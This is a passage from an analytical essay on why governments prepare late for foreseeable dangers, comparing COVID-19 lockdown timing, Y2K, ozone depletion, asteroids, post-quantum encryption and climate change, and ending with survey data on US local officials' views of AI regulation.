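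The Independent Panel used the same phrase, "a lost month", about the whole world, so a specifically British failing cannot be the main explanation. WHO's declaration of 30 January was the highest alert it could issue. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, but PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* points out that the declaration prompted little preparation. It was an obvious trigger for action, but most countries had never decided what they would do in response.

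The panel said governments did not act because they did not fully understand the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed cheaper than acting while they were unsure how bad the disease would be. Waiting would have been cheaper if the virus had died out, but much of what Hallett wanted in February would still have cost little. Officials could have expanded testing and worked out how a lockdown would begin and end, which none of the four governments had done by 23 March. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett found that by the time the governments first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was too late to avoid one.

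### The price of a week

When infections double at a steady rate, a delay multiplies them by

2^(days of delay ÷ doubling time in days)

Suppose that 1,000 people a day are catching the virus on the day a government could act.

| Doubling time | New infections a day after one week | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5,000 | 128,000 |
| 3.5 days | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| 4 days | 3,400 | 38,000 |
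| 6.5 days | 2,100 | 9,400 |

A week's delay does much of its damage after the week is over. Suppose that infections, which were doubling every 3.5 days, halve every two weeks after a lockdown. If the government locks down at 1,000 infections a day, about 5,000 people catch the virus before the lockdown and 20,000 after it, because infections fall much more slowly than they rose. Waiting a week quadruples both numbers, so the whole wave infects about 100,000 people instead of 25,000. It also takes four weeks of lockdown to get back to 1,000 infections a day. A government that delays to protect people's freedom may therefore end up restricting it for longer.

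British modellers overestimated the doubling time until the middle of March. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs in July 2020 that SAGE changed its advice when it saw that cases were doubling every three days "instead of six or seven" (quoted on the blog julesandjames, 2023). A week's delay multiplied infections by five, when at the slower rate it would have roughly doubled them. Ministers who thought they had a little time were relying partly on their advisers' wrong estimate.

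The same arithmetic explains why mild measures can work if they come early. Three weeks before a country reaches 64,000 infections a day, it may have only 1,000, and contact tracing and voluntary isolation have some chance of controlling an outbreak that small. Hallett thought that if the voluntary restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. Woolhouse, writing in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, agrees that the lockdown was avoidable and complains that the inquiry heard surprisingly little about how to avoid it. Most witnesses argued instead for locking down a week earlier, while Hancock said three weeks.

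### The disputed 23,000

Hallett's most quoted finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage comes from Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London and a paper by Knock and colleagues. Their model used data on deaths, hospital patients and tests to estimate how fast the virus was spreading in each region and in care homes, and how much transmission fell as restrictions came in. When they reran it with the restrictions a week earlier, the model gave about 25,600 deaths instead of 48,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. The number of lives saved could therefore range from about 10,000 to 33,000, even if the model's assumptions are right.

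The inquiry also described the calculation wrongly. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, a letter of February 2026, reported that Ferguson had confirmed the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 deaths are therefore the estimated result of introducing all these measures a week late, and the lockdown's delay accounts for only part of them. The regulator also objected to the inquiry's claim that modelling had "established" the figure. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the inquiry that the word was "too definitive", but that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

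Critics also object, more basically, that people were already changing their behaviour before the lockdown. An article in The Independent describes a huge fall in social contact during March and says that The Times ran the headline "Britain in lockdown" on 17 March, six days before the legal order. Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that fatal infections had probably begun to fall before 23 March. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, a 2024 paper on the British response, adds that epidemic models neglected most of the variation between individuals. For example, if the people with the most contacts catch a virus first, its spread may slow sooner than a simple model predicts.

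This objection weakens the case for the legal order much more than the case for acting sooner. If most of the benefit came from voluntary caution, ministers could have gained most of it by asking for that caution earlier. But the objection also reveals a weakness in the model, because people might not have stayed at home so willingly a week earlier, when fewer were dying and the news from Italy was less frightening.

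A writer in UnHerd (2025) goes further and calls it "simply not credible" that one week could have almost halved the number of deaths. The article cites a review of many studies which found that lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by about 3% on average, and another study which found that excess deaths were no lower in countries that locked down earlier. Such comparisons are difficult because countries define lockdown differently and imposed it at different stages of the virus's spread. The size of the 48% reduction alone doesn't make it implausible. The simple formula gives a reduction of 70% to 80% if cases double every three or four days, and 48% if they double about once a week. Acting a week earlier in these conditions very probably saves many thousands of lives, but the figure of 23,000 is an estimate rather than a count.

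### Late again

By the autumn of 2020 nobody in government could claim ignorance, because scientists had predicted a second wave since the spring and Britain now had far more tests and better data. On 21 September SAGE recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, and the four chief medical officers raised the official alert level from three to four. The alert levels did not oblige ministers to take any particular action. The next day Johnson announced measures that included closing pubs in England at 10 p.m.

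| Government | What it did in autumn 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| England | Limited gatherings to six people and set regional tiers | National lockdown on 5 November |
| Wales | Received advice to restrict further on 5 October; began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October | Highest age-adjusted death rate of the four from August to December |
| Northern Ireland | Began four weeks of restrictions on 16 October, although advisers wanted six | Extended them by a week, let them lapse for a week, then brought them back for two |
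| Scotland | Stopped household visits in late September; added national and local limits in October | Slower growth and no national lockdown in the autumn |

The one-week lapse in Northern Ireland coincided with a 25% rise in cases. Hallett described decision-making there as chaotic and blamed political disputes between ministers. She called the repetition of the spring's mistakes "inexcusable".

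Scotland acted while infections were still fairly low. When Nicola Sturgeon, its first minister, announced new restrictions on 7 October, infections were at about 13% of their March peak and growing by 7% a day, according to The Courier's *Sober October*. At that rate they double about every ten days, so a week's delay would have raised them by about 60%, compared with 400% at March's rate of growth. If infections in Wales were growing at the Scottish rate, they would have more than tripled in the 18 days between the advice and the firebreak. The Scottish Government's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): additional measures* (2020) set tighter limits for the central belt, where infection was most common. A few weeks later, the Scottish Government's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): Scotland's Strategic Framework* replaced these case-by-case decisions with five levels of protection, each with its own restrictions.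 That comes close to a contingency plan, although ministers still had to choose the level.

Scotland had also lifted its first lockdown more gradually than England, which may have left it with fewer infections in the autumn. But Wales and Northern Ireland had lifted theirs gradually too, and did worse.

Disagreement among experts made it easier to wait. In September Johnson met a group that included two critics of lockdowns, Carl Heneghan and Sunetra Gupta, to discuss a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. According to Honigsbaum's *Lockdown Redux*, Heneghan believed the virus was already "endemic". It was reasonable to hear from critics, but the two sides could argue for weeks while infections kept growing, and Johnson had no rule for what to do in the meantime.

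All four governments were late again when Alpha, a variant that spread more easily, emerged in Kent. Hallett considered such a variant "entirely foreseeable". But ministers kept their plans to relax restrictions over Christmas until infections had become critical. In January 2021 they closed schools and locked down again, even in Scotland, which had done well in the autumn.

The governments did better against Delta, the next major variant, in the spring of 2021. They postponed lifting restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated first, and England delayed the last step from 21 June to 19 July. So governments can learn, although these did so only after three lockdowns, and the delay was easier to defend with vaccines on the way. But the improvement was limited. Officials had repeatedly named a variant that could evade immunity as the biggest strategic risk, yet Hallett found that there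 was no detailed contingency plan for one when Omicron arrived that winter. Omicron was milder, but more than 30,000 people in Britain died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022.

### What governments did once they moved

The same governments also did things in 2020 that few people would have thought possible a year earlier. On 20 March, three days before the lockdown, the British government promised to pay 80% of the wages of people who could not work, up to £2,500 a month. The Treasury had to improvise this furlough scheme, which eventually supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion. Unemployment peaked at just over 5%, although the official forecaster had feared about 12%. In the United States, Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion by the end of March. On the measure that counts government aid, US poverty fell in 2020 from nearly 12% of the population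 to about 9%. The Independent Panel noted that governments gave income support to millions in places where people had considered it politically impossible.

Vaccines are the best example for people who think a late reaction can be good enough. The fastest anyone had previously developed a vaccine for a new disease was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Britain approved a COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

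Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced on 15 May 2020, was the largest government effort. Companies normally finish testing a vaccine before they build the factories to make it, because most candidates fail. The American government took on that risk by paying for manufacturing while the trials were still running, knowing that it might have to throw the doses away. It backed half a dozen candidates of three types. The programme began with almost $10 billion, about as much as the US health department had wanted for a standing emergency fund after Crimson Contagion, and had committed about $18 billion by the end of the year. The Independent Panel expected the world to lose $10 trillion of output by the end of 2021, or nearly $14 billion a day over two years. On those figures, the programme would have paid for itself if it ended the crisis two days sooner.

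Warp Speed does not deserve all the credit for the vaccines. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, who made the first vaccine that Britain and the United States approved, took no development money from the programme, although they had an American order for 100 million doses worth $1.95 billion. The programme was also much better at making vaccines than at getting people vaccinated. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million.

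Estimates of how many lives vaccines saved vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or 19.8 million after allowing for deaths that countries had not recorded. John Ioannidis and colleagues made more cautious assumptions about how deadly the virus was and how well the vaccines protected people. Their 2025 estimate was about 2.5 million deaths prevented up to the end of 2024. For England alone, public health officials and Cambridge researchers estimated that vaccines had prevented more than 120,000 deaths by September 2021. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the government would not have brought back restrictions without vaccines. Even half of it would be well over twice the 23,000 deaths that the inquiry attributed to a week's delay.

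### How much of it was really late

Governments were late to spend money on vaccines, but scientists had already done much of the research needed to make them. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, so that it did not provoke harmful inflammation. In 2017, scientists working on MERS published a way to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna, an American company that had been working with government scientists on a MERS vaccine, could therefore settle the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. A volunteer in Seattle received the first dose on 16 March, the day Johnson asked people to avoid contact. The Oxford team behind the AstraZeneca vaccine had tested a MERS vaccine of the same type on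 volunteers in 2018.

Only some of this was deliberate preparation for a pandemic. Karikó struggled for years to fund research that few people thought useful. But governments and charities had set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and it was already paying for work on MERS vaccines. If the new virus had come from a family that nobody had studied, a vaccine would probably have taken much longer, even with the same $18 billion.

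Even the furlough scheme, the most improvised of these successes, depended on a system in place since 2013, under which British employers reported their payrolls to the tax office every time they paid their staff. Officials could therefore check claims against existing records and pay within days. Many American states ran unemployment benefits on computer systems too old to calculate a share of each person's wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, which left many people with more than they had earned at work.

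Mass contact tracing in England had no such foundation. Public Health England had a working test early in 2020 but could not run it on a large scale, and ministers eventually budgeted £37 billion over two years for a new test and trace service. In March 2021 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found no clear evidence of how effective the service had been overall. Ministers had justified much of the spending as a way to avoid another lockdown, but England had gone into two more by then.

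## Technological dangers foreseen years ahead, and when governments prepared

Governments had only weeks to act once the COVID-19 virus appeared, but they often have decades to prepare for a technological danger. Scientists can sometimes work out how a machine or a chemical will cause harm long before it does. Five well-known cases show how governments used that time: the year-2000 computer fault, damage to the ozone layer, asteroids, quantum computers that could break encryption, and climate change. Asteroids are a natural danger, but governments can only act on them with modern telescopes and spacecraft.

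### The year-2000 fault

Early programmers wrote years with two digits to save scarce storage space. In 1999 a computer could subtract 65 from 99 to work out that someone born in 1965 turned 34 that year. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. The same mistake could cause errors in payrolls, loans and expiry dates in thousands of organisations at once.

Robert Bemer, who wrote much of the programming language COBOL, found a way to include four-digit years in the late 1950s. He later tried to get the American government to declare 1970 "the year of the computer" to draw attention to the problem of two-digit years, according to The Independent. When that failed, he published warnings in 1971 and 1979. Time's *The History And The Hype* recounts that people derided them, and that the Pentagon promised to adopt four-digit years around 1974 but never did. Bemer could give the exact date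 of the danger and a remedy, but in 1971 that date was almost 30 years away.

Small failures helped to change people's minds about the Y2K problem. In 1992 a school invited a 104-year-old American woman to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". But most of the people who understood the problem did not control the budgets. A British survey of 535 organisations from May 1995, quoted in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), found that 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had fully checked their systems.

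Auditors helped close this gap. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof that essential systems would keep working, so company directors could no longer leave the matter to technicians.

Governments began to act at about the same time. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of the Year 2000 computer problem and urged President Bill Clinton to put someone in charge of it, while Britain's deputy prime minister asked every department how prepared it was. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that some American financial regulators still showed "little more than a general awareness" of the problem before a hearing in July 1997. In February 1998 Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen, a special assistant to the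 president. It created more than 20 working groups, in which federal agencies and trade associations together led each industry's preparations. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funding and passed a law protecting companies that shared information in good faith.

Much of the emergency planning came very late. In February 1999 the Senate committee found that FEMA's contingency plans were still in draft and that the country had no national plan for keeping essential services running. Other countries started later still. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, "probably half of whom weren't sure why they were there", according to Koskinen. By the next meeting, six months later, nearly all of the more than 170 countries attending had begun a serious national effort.

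The United States spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Estimates for the whole world range from $300 billion to $500 billion. When the date came, hundreds of systems failed, but people fixed most of them quickly. One of the more serious faults, in a computer system used in nine British hospitals, went unnoticed for a while. The system miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

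### Whether the work was needed

So little went wrong that many people concluded the danger had been imaginary. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern European countries and many small American firms did little or nothing, yet none suffered serious disruption. In September 1999 the Senate committee had named Italy, China and Russia among the countries whose possible breakdowns worried it most, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*.

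Quiggin, an economist, also makes an argument that does not depend on hindsight. Gartner, a consultancy that had promoted concern about the Y2K bug, expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999 and 65% in 2000, or roughly twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the best forecast for 2000 was also none. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have checked only a few critical systems in advance and otherwise waited to repair whatever broke.

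The weakness of this argument is that many large organisations had already repaired their critical systems by 1999, so the quiet year was partly a result of those repairs. Engineers had found dangerous faults. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its clocks forward in 1998, the reactor shut down because the plant's computers could not recognise the date. Britain's defence ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

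Countries that started late also benefited from the work of others. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of computer code, but automated tools eventually cut this to a few cents. Multinational companies fixed their foreign operations, and suppliers corrected equipment that they sold everywhere. Italy had also done some work of its own. Thomas cites estimates of 1999 spending divided by the number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much each country relied on computers. The United States spent about $195 per telephone line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. The gap in total spending was probably larger, because the United States had started years earlier.

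Quiggin replies that if it was so easy to benefit from other countries' work, Australia should have copied Italy. Copying Italy would have been sensible for Australia alone, but somebody had to pay for the tools first.

Some of the spending was clearly excessive. In late 1998 experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests a year later put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The research company IDC thought the world had overspent by $70 billion, Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. IDC estimated total spending at $320 billion. The chairman of New Zealand's year-2000 commission objected that IDC had drawn its conclusion from countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which relied much less on computers.

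A fifth seems more plausible than Quiggin's "most", but nobody did a proper evaluation, and the main witnesses all had a stake in the answer. Thomas had led a consultancy's year-2000 business, the senators were judging their own work, and Quiggin had publicly dismissed the danger beforehand.

Quiggin's explanation for the overspending is more convincing than his estimate of its size. Managers risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if they did nothing and a system failed, but nobody would blame them for spending too much. Intelligence officials usually have the opposite problem, because they are blamed for raising false alarms. The incentives differed because everyone knew the date and who owned each computer, so nobody could claim to have been surprised or to have thought someone else was dealing with it.

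### The ozone layer

Nobody could say when the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, would be destroyed. Companies had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators since the 1930s, and later in spray cans and foam, because they were not flammable or toxic. Scientists had not considered that CFCs might damage the ozone layer until 1974, according to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing analysis of a large study of past hazards.

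That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, in California, worked out what happened to the gases after people released them. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland had no measurements showing that the ozone layer had thinned, and CFC producers called the idea speculative.

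The American government nevertheless acted quickly. The National Academy of Sciences supported the theory in 1976, and regulators banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Spray cans were easy to change because manufacturers could use other gases or a simple pump. There was no cheap substitute for CFCs in refrigeration or foam, and progress on those uses largely stopped. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. Britain and France, which also had large producers, opposed strict international limits.

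In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this ozone hole, which served as a warning. The European Environment Agency notes that the discovery was a lucky by-product of research done for another purpose, so it is weak evidence for the value of deliberate monitoring.

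DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes for CFCs within about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole in the ozone layer, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, committing to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Later agreements banned CFCs completely and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Rich countries stopped almost all production in 1996. The ozone layer is recovering, and scientists expect the hole to close in the second half of this century.

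### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer rich in iridium, a metal common in asteroids but rare in the Earth's crust. Their theory implied that another such impact could happen, although the chance in any given year was tiny.

NASA, the American space agency, gave Congress a plan for a telescope survey of asteroids in 1992. Two years later, pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. It announced in 2011 that it had succeeded, slightly late. None of those it found will hit the Earth in the next century.

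A smaller asteroid could still destroy a city. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of those more than 140 metres across by 2020, but by then NASA had found fewer than half. It had little money for the search. Its budget for this work was only about $4 million in 2009, and reached about $40 million in 2014. In 2013 an asteroid roughly 20 metres across, which no telescope had detected, exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people.

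NASA has also shown that it can push an asteroid. In September 2022 it deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73-second change NASA would have counted as a success.

Asteroid defence also has a trigger agreed in advance, which most countries lacked for pandemics in January 2020. An international network of observatories issues a warning if an asteroid more than ten metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. If the asteroid is over 50 metres wide and could hit within 50 years, space agencies also begin planning a mission. This happened in January 2025 with an asteroid called 2024 YR4. Its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 briefly rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero as astronomers tracked it. Responding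 to the false alarm took little more than telescope time and some meetings.

### Encryption and quantum computers

Much of today's encryption relies on ordinary computers taking far too long to be practical when they split a very large number into its prime factors. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to calculate, could do it quickly. Nobody had built a useful quantum computer then, and nobody has yet built one large enough to break this encryption. Governments also have a reason to want such a machine, as they did with the atomic bomb, because the first to own one could read its rivals' secrets.

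The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, announced in 2015 that it would move to cryptographic methods that could resist a quantum computer. The next year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers around the world to propose new methods and try to break one another's. The review was worth the time because it exposed weak candidates before they could become standards. In 2022 researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, eight years after the review began.

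So a remedy exists, but replacing the old encryption everywhere is a huge job. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), an audit of 24 federal agencies by Congress's spending watchdog, found that none had fully carried out three practices needed to prepare for the change. The auditors partly blamed a shortage of cryptography experts, and some agencies had no proper way to list their vulnerable systems or work out the cost of replacing them. The findings may be out of date, since the report is the public version of a confidential one from September 2025.

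The government has pushed harder since then. In June 2026 the White House budget office told agencies to replace their encryption in phases and submit plans for doing so (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). In October NIST published the final version of its guide to the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (Dille, 2026) links this guide to a recent executive order by President Trump. Federal agencies now have a deadline of 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*), although the danger itself had no set date.

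The new deadline may still be too late for some secrets, because a spy can copy an encrypted message today and read it once the machine exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca described the problem with a simple rule. Information is at risk if

years needed to replace the encryption + years the information must stay secret > years until the machine exists

Suppose an agency needs five years to replace its encryption, and its messages must stay secret for ten. The old encryption must then hold for 15 years. Some experts whom GAO cites expect that within 10 to 20 years a quantum computer will be able to break it, so a few of the agency's secrets could already be lost. In December 2026 the NSA urged owners of national security systems to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster. It said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages, and that some equipment on sale today might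 be impossible to secure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

Parts of the internet have changed much faster. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare, a large network company, used the new methods to agree on encryption keys. A few companies control most web browsers and servers and can change them with a software update. A government department, by contrast, may have thousands of old systems from different suppliers and nobody whose main job is to replace their encryption.

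### Climate change

American presidents began receiving official advice about climate change before the other four dangers came to public attention. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers told him that carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas could noticeably change the climate by 2000, perhaps harmfully. The only remedy they discussed was spreading reflective particles over the ocean, and they did not suggest burning less fuel.

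A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney concluded in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, an estimate that has barely changed since. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science. In 1992 they agreed on a convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but it did not require any country to cut emissions by a fixed amount. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by about two-thirds, from roughly 23 billion tonnes to 38 billion.

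Some of the later action has worked. Electricity from new solar farms became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023, partly because governments subsidised solar power while it was still expensive. Britain has roughly halved the emissions produced on its territory since 1990. But for decades a serious cut in emissions would have raised energy bills for almost everyone and put coal and oil companies out of business, and each country would have paid for its own cuts while the whole world shared the benefit.

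### How long each step took

The table shows how many years passed between one step and the next. The dates refer mainly to the United States.

| Danger | First prominent warning | Until officials accepted it | Until a treaty, rule or official programme | Until the remedy was largely in place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 fault | 1971 | 25 (1996) | 2 (1998) | 1 (1999) | 28 |
| Ozone layer | 1974 | 2 (1976) | 2 (1978) | 18 (1996) | 22 |
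| Asteroids over 1 km | 1980 | 12 (1992) | 6 (1998) | 13 (2011) | 31 |
| Quantum codebreaking | 1994 | 21 (2015) | 1 (2016) | At least 15 (2031 deadline) | At least 37 |
| Climate change | 1965 | 23 (1988) | 4 (1992) | 34 so far | 61 so far |

Many of these dates are debatable. Bemer wrote for other specialists, and if the count for the year-2000 fault began with a widely read 1993 article in *Computerworld*, officials would have taken three years to accept it instead of 25. The remedies also differ, since finding the large asteroids is only part of protecting the Earth from them.

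Even so, the time taken to put a remedy in place varied far more than the time taken to create a rule or programme. In every case, officials created some kind of rule or programme within six years of accepting the danger. Putting the remedy in place then took one year for the computer fault, but for climate change it has taken more than three decades and is far from finished. Four differences between the cases help to explain this.

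| Danger | Date | Cheap remedy | Who had the job | Who stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 fault | Exact | Yes for each system, though costly in total | The owner of each system | Almost nobody |
| Ozone layer | None | For sprays from the start, for other uses from the late 1980s | A few producers and their regulators | A few producers |
| Asteroids over 1 km | None until astronomers find one on course for the Earth | Yes, telescopes | NASA | Nobody |
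| Quantum codebreaking | None, so the government set one | Since 2024, but slow to install | Each agency, often with no expert | Almost nobody |
| Climate change | None | Not until the 2010s | Nobody for the world as a whole | Fossil-fuel producers, and most people through energy bills |

Public awareness of the danger explains much less. Climate change is probably the best-known of the five, and it has the worst record. Few voters have asked a candidate about asteroids, but NASA has found nearly all the large ones.

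These differences would also change the energy minister's calculation about solar storms. If the danger had a known date within the minister's term, the minister would almost certainly face it in office. A cheap remedy would take less money, and one that left no group worse off would provoke less anger. If preparing were clearly one person's job, that person would get most of the credit or blame. A distant date has little effect, which is why Bemer's precise warning achieved nothing in 1971 and a great deal of work began when the date was only a few years away.

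### The case that fits worst

The ozone layer is the hardest case for this explanation. The threat had no date, and in 1974 nobody had the job of protecting the ozone layer. Powerful companies produced CFCs and fought regulation. Yet officials accepted the warning within two years, faster than in any other case, and awareness seems to have been an important reason. News of the theory alarmed Americans, many of whom stopped buying CFC sprays before any law required it. The manufacturer Johnson Wax gave up CFCs in 1975. People who think clear warnings are usually enough can reasonably cite this as their best example.

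The price of the remedy still explains much of what followed. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs only where substitutes were cheap, and it waited about a decade to restrict other uses, although people knew just as much about the danger. Progress resumed after DuPont said that it could make alternatives. But the hole over Antarctica had appeared the year before, so nobody can say how much of the progress was due to the cheaper remedy and how much to the hole. Public alarm may also have helped produce the substitutes, since DuPont was unlikely to spend money on them without the prospect of a law.

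Government agencies have been slow to change their encryption to prepare for quantum computers, even though hardly anyone loses from the change, the standards exist, and each agency is responsible for its own systems. The reason may be that nobody knows when quantum computers will be able to break current encryption. The 2031 deadline will help test this, because if agencies meet it, an artificial deadline can work almost as well as one set by events.

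Five cases cannot prove any of this, especially with four possible explanations and famous cases whose outcomes are already known. The explanations also overlap. A cheap remedy usually leaves few people worse off, and it makes it easier to give someone the job of dealing with the danger. Another writer could choose five other cases and find that wealth, luck or a few determined officials mattered more.

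### A larger sample, and how often the warnings were false

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two large collections of case studies under the title *Late lessons from early warnings*. The 2001 volume covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. It reports that years or decades usually passed between the first credible scientific warning and effective action, and in some cases more than a century. British warnings about asbestos, for example, date from 1898. Governments sometimes ignored even what the agency's *Conclusions* calls "loud and late" warnings.

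The editors' explanations partly support the pattern in the five cases. They blame short-term economic and political interests for the neglect of warnings about asbestos, industrial chemicals called PCBs, pollution of the Great Lakes and sulphur dioxide. None of these four dangers had a known date, and a remedy would have cost established industries money. But the editors also found that in most cases somebody had relevant information that never reached the decision-makers. With mad cow disease in Britain, officials also failed to look for answers. The government reassured the public that it had no evidence of certain risks, but it took three years to begin the research that eventually showed cows could pass the disease to their calves.

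Early warning signs were common. In six of the cases, including asbestos, benzene and radiation, quick, visible injuries appeared before the slower, less obvious harm, sometimes many decades before. Regulators still responded slowly in several of these six. There were no such early injuries with CFCs or mad cow disease.

These collections have the same selection bias as most research on warnings. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that in most of its cases, warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

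The first volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but thought none of them suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and found that four had been false alarms. Besides swine flu, these were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on using radiation to kill germs in food, and extra planting of maize to replace losses to a disease that did not return in force. Such mistakes can be hard to avoid. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, and scientists only later established that it did so in a way that does not occur in people.

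About a third of the 88 dangers, or roughly 29, proved real, and four were false alarms. Among the dangers with a clear answer, then, about one in eight was a false alarm, rather than the 5% that four out of 88 would suggest. Even that figure is unreliable. It may be too high because the list came from critics of regulation, who would naturally pick the warnings most likely to be wrong. It may be too low because Hansen and Tickner left out alarms on which no government had acted, and counted an alarm as false only if scientists were at least 67% confident that the danger did not exist.

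The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group critical of environmental regulation, rightly criticised this narrow definition on the Cambridge Network's website. But it went too far in suggesting that the agency thought it was still an open question whether vaccines cause autism, since Hansen and Tickner explain at length that large studies had found no link.

edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the first volume's editors included the year-2000 fault among the possible false alarms they suggested for later study. Because the fault was real, it would not meet Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm, even if Quiggin is right about the waste. Their count therefore leaves out real dangers on which governments spent far too much.

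## What governments know about AI, and what plans they have

The Y2K bug had a fixed deadline, but nobody knows when a dangerous AI system might appear, or whether one will. Some very rich companies would also lose money if governments held the technology back. Judging by earlier technological dangers, governments will probably prepare slowly even if they understand the problem well.

### What officials know

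American local officials quickly changed their minds about AI. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| Share of officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% |
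| Thought so, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Thought so, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be good | 37% | 22% |
| Expected it to be bad | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation was almost certainly real, because chance would rarely shift the overall figure by more than six points in samples of this size. ChatGPT is the obvious cause, though Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out others. They expect support to jump again when AI makes another sudden advance. Being able to try ChatGPT for themselves probably did more to change officials' minds than any briefing.

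Across the two surveys, 52% of local officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed. Most nevertheless wanted somebody to regulate AI, though 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about it themselves in the next few years. The dangers they most often expected were surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), which are closer to everyday politics than loss of control is. These figures are more than three years old, and local officials would not lead the response to a national emergency.

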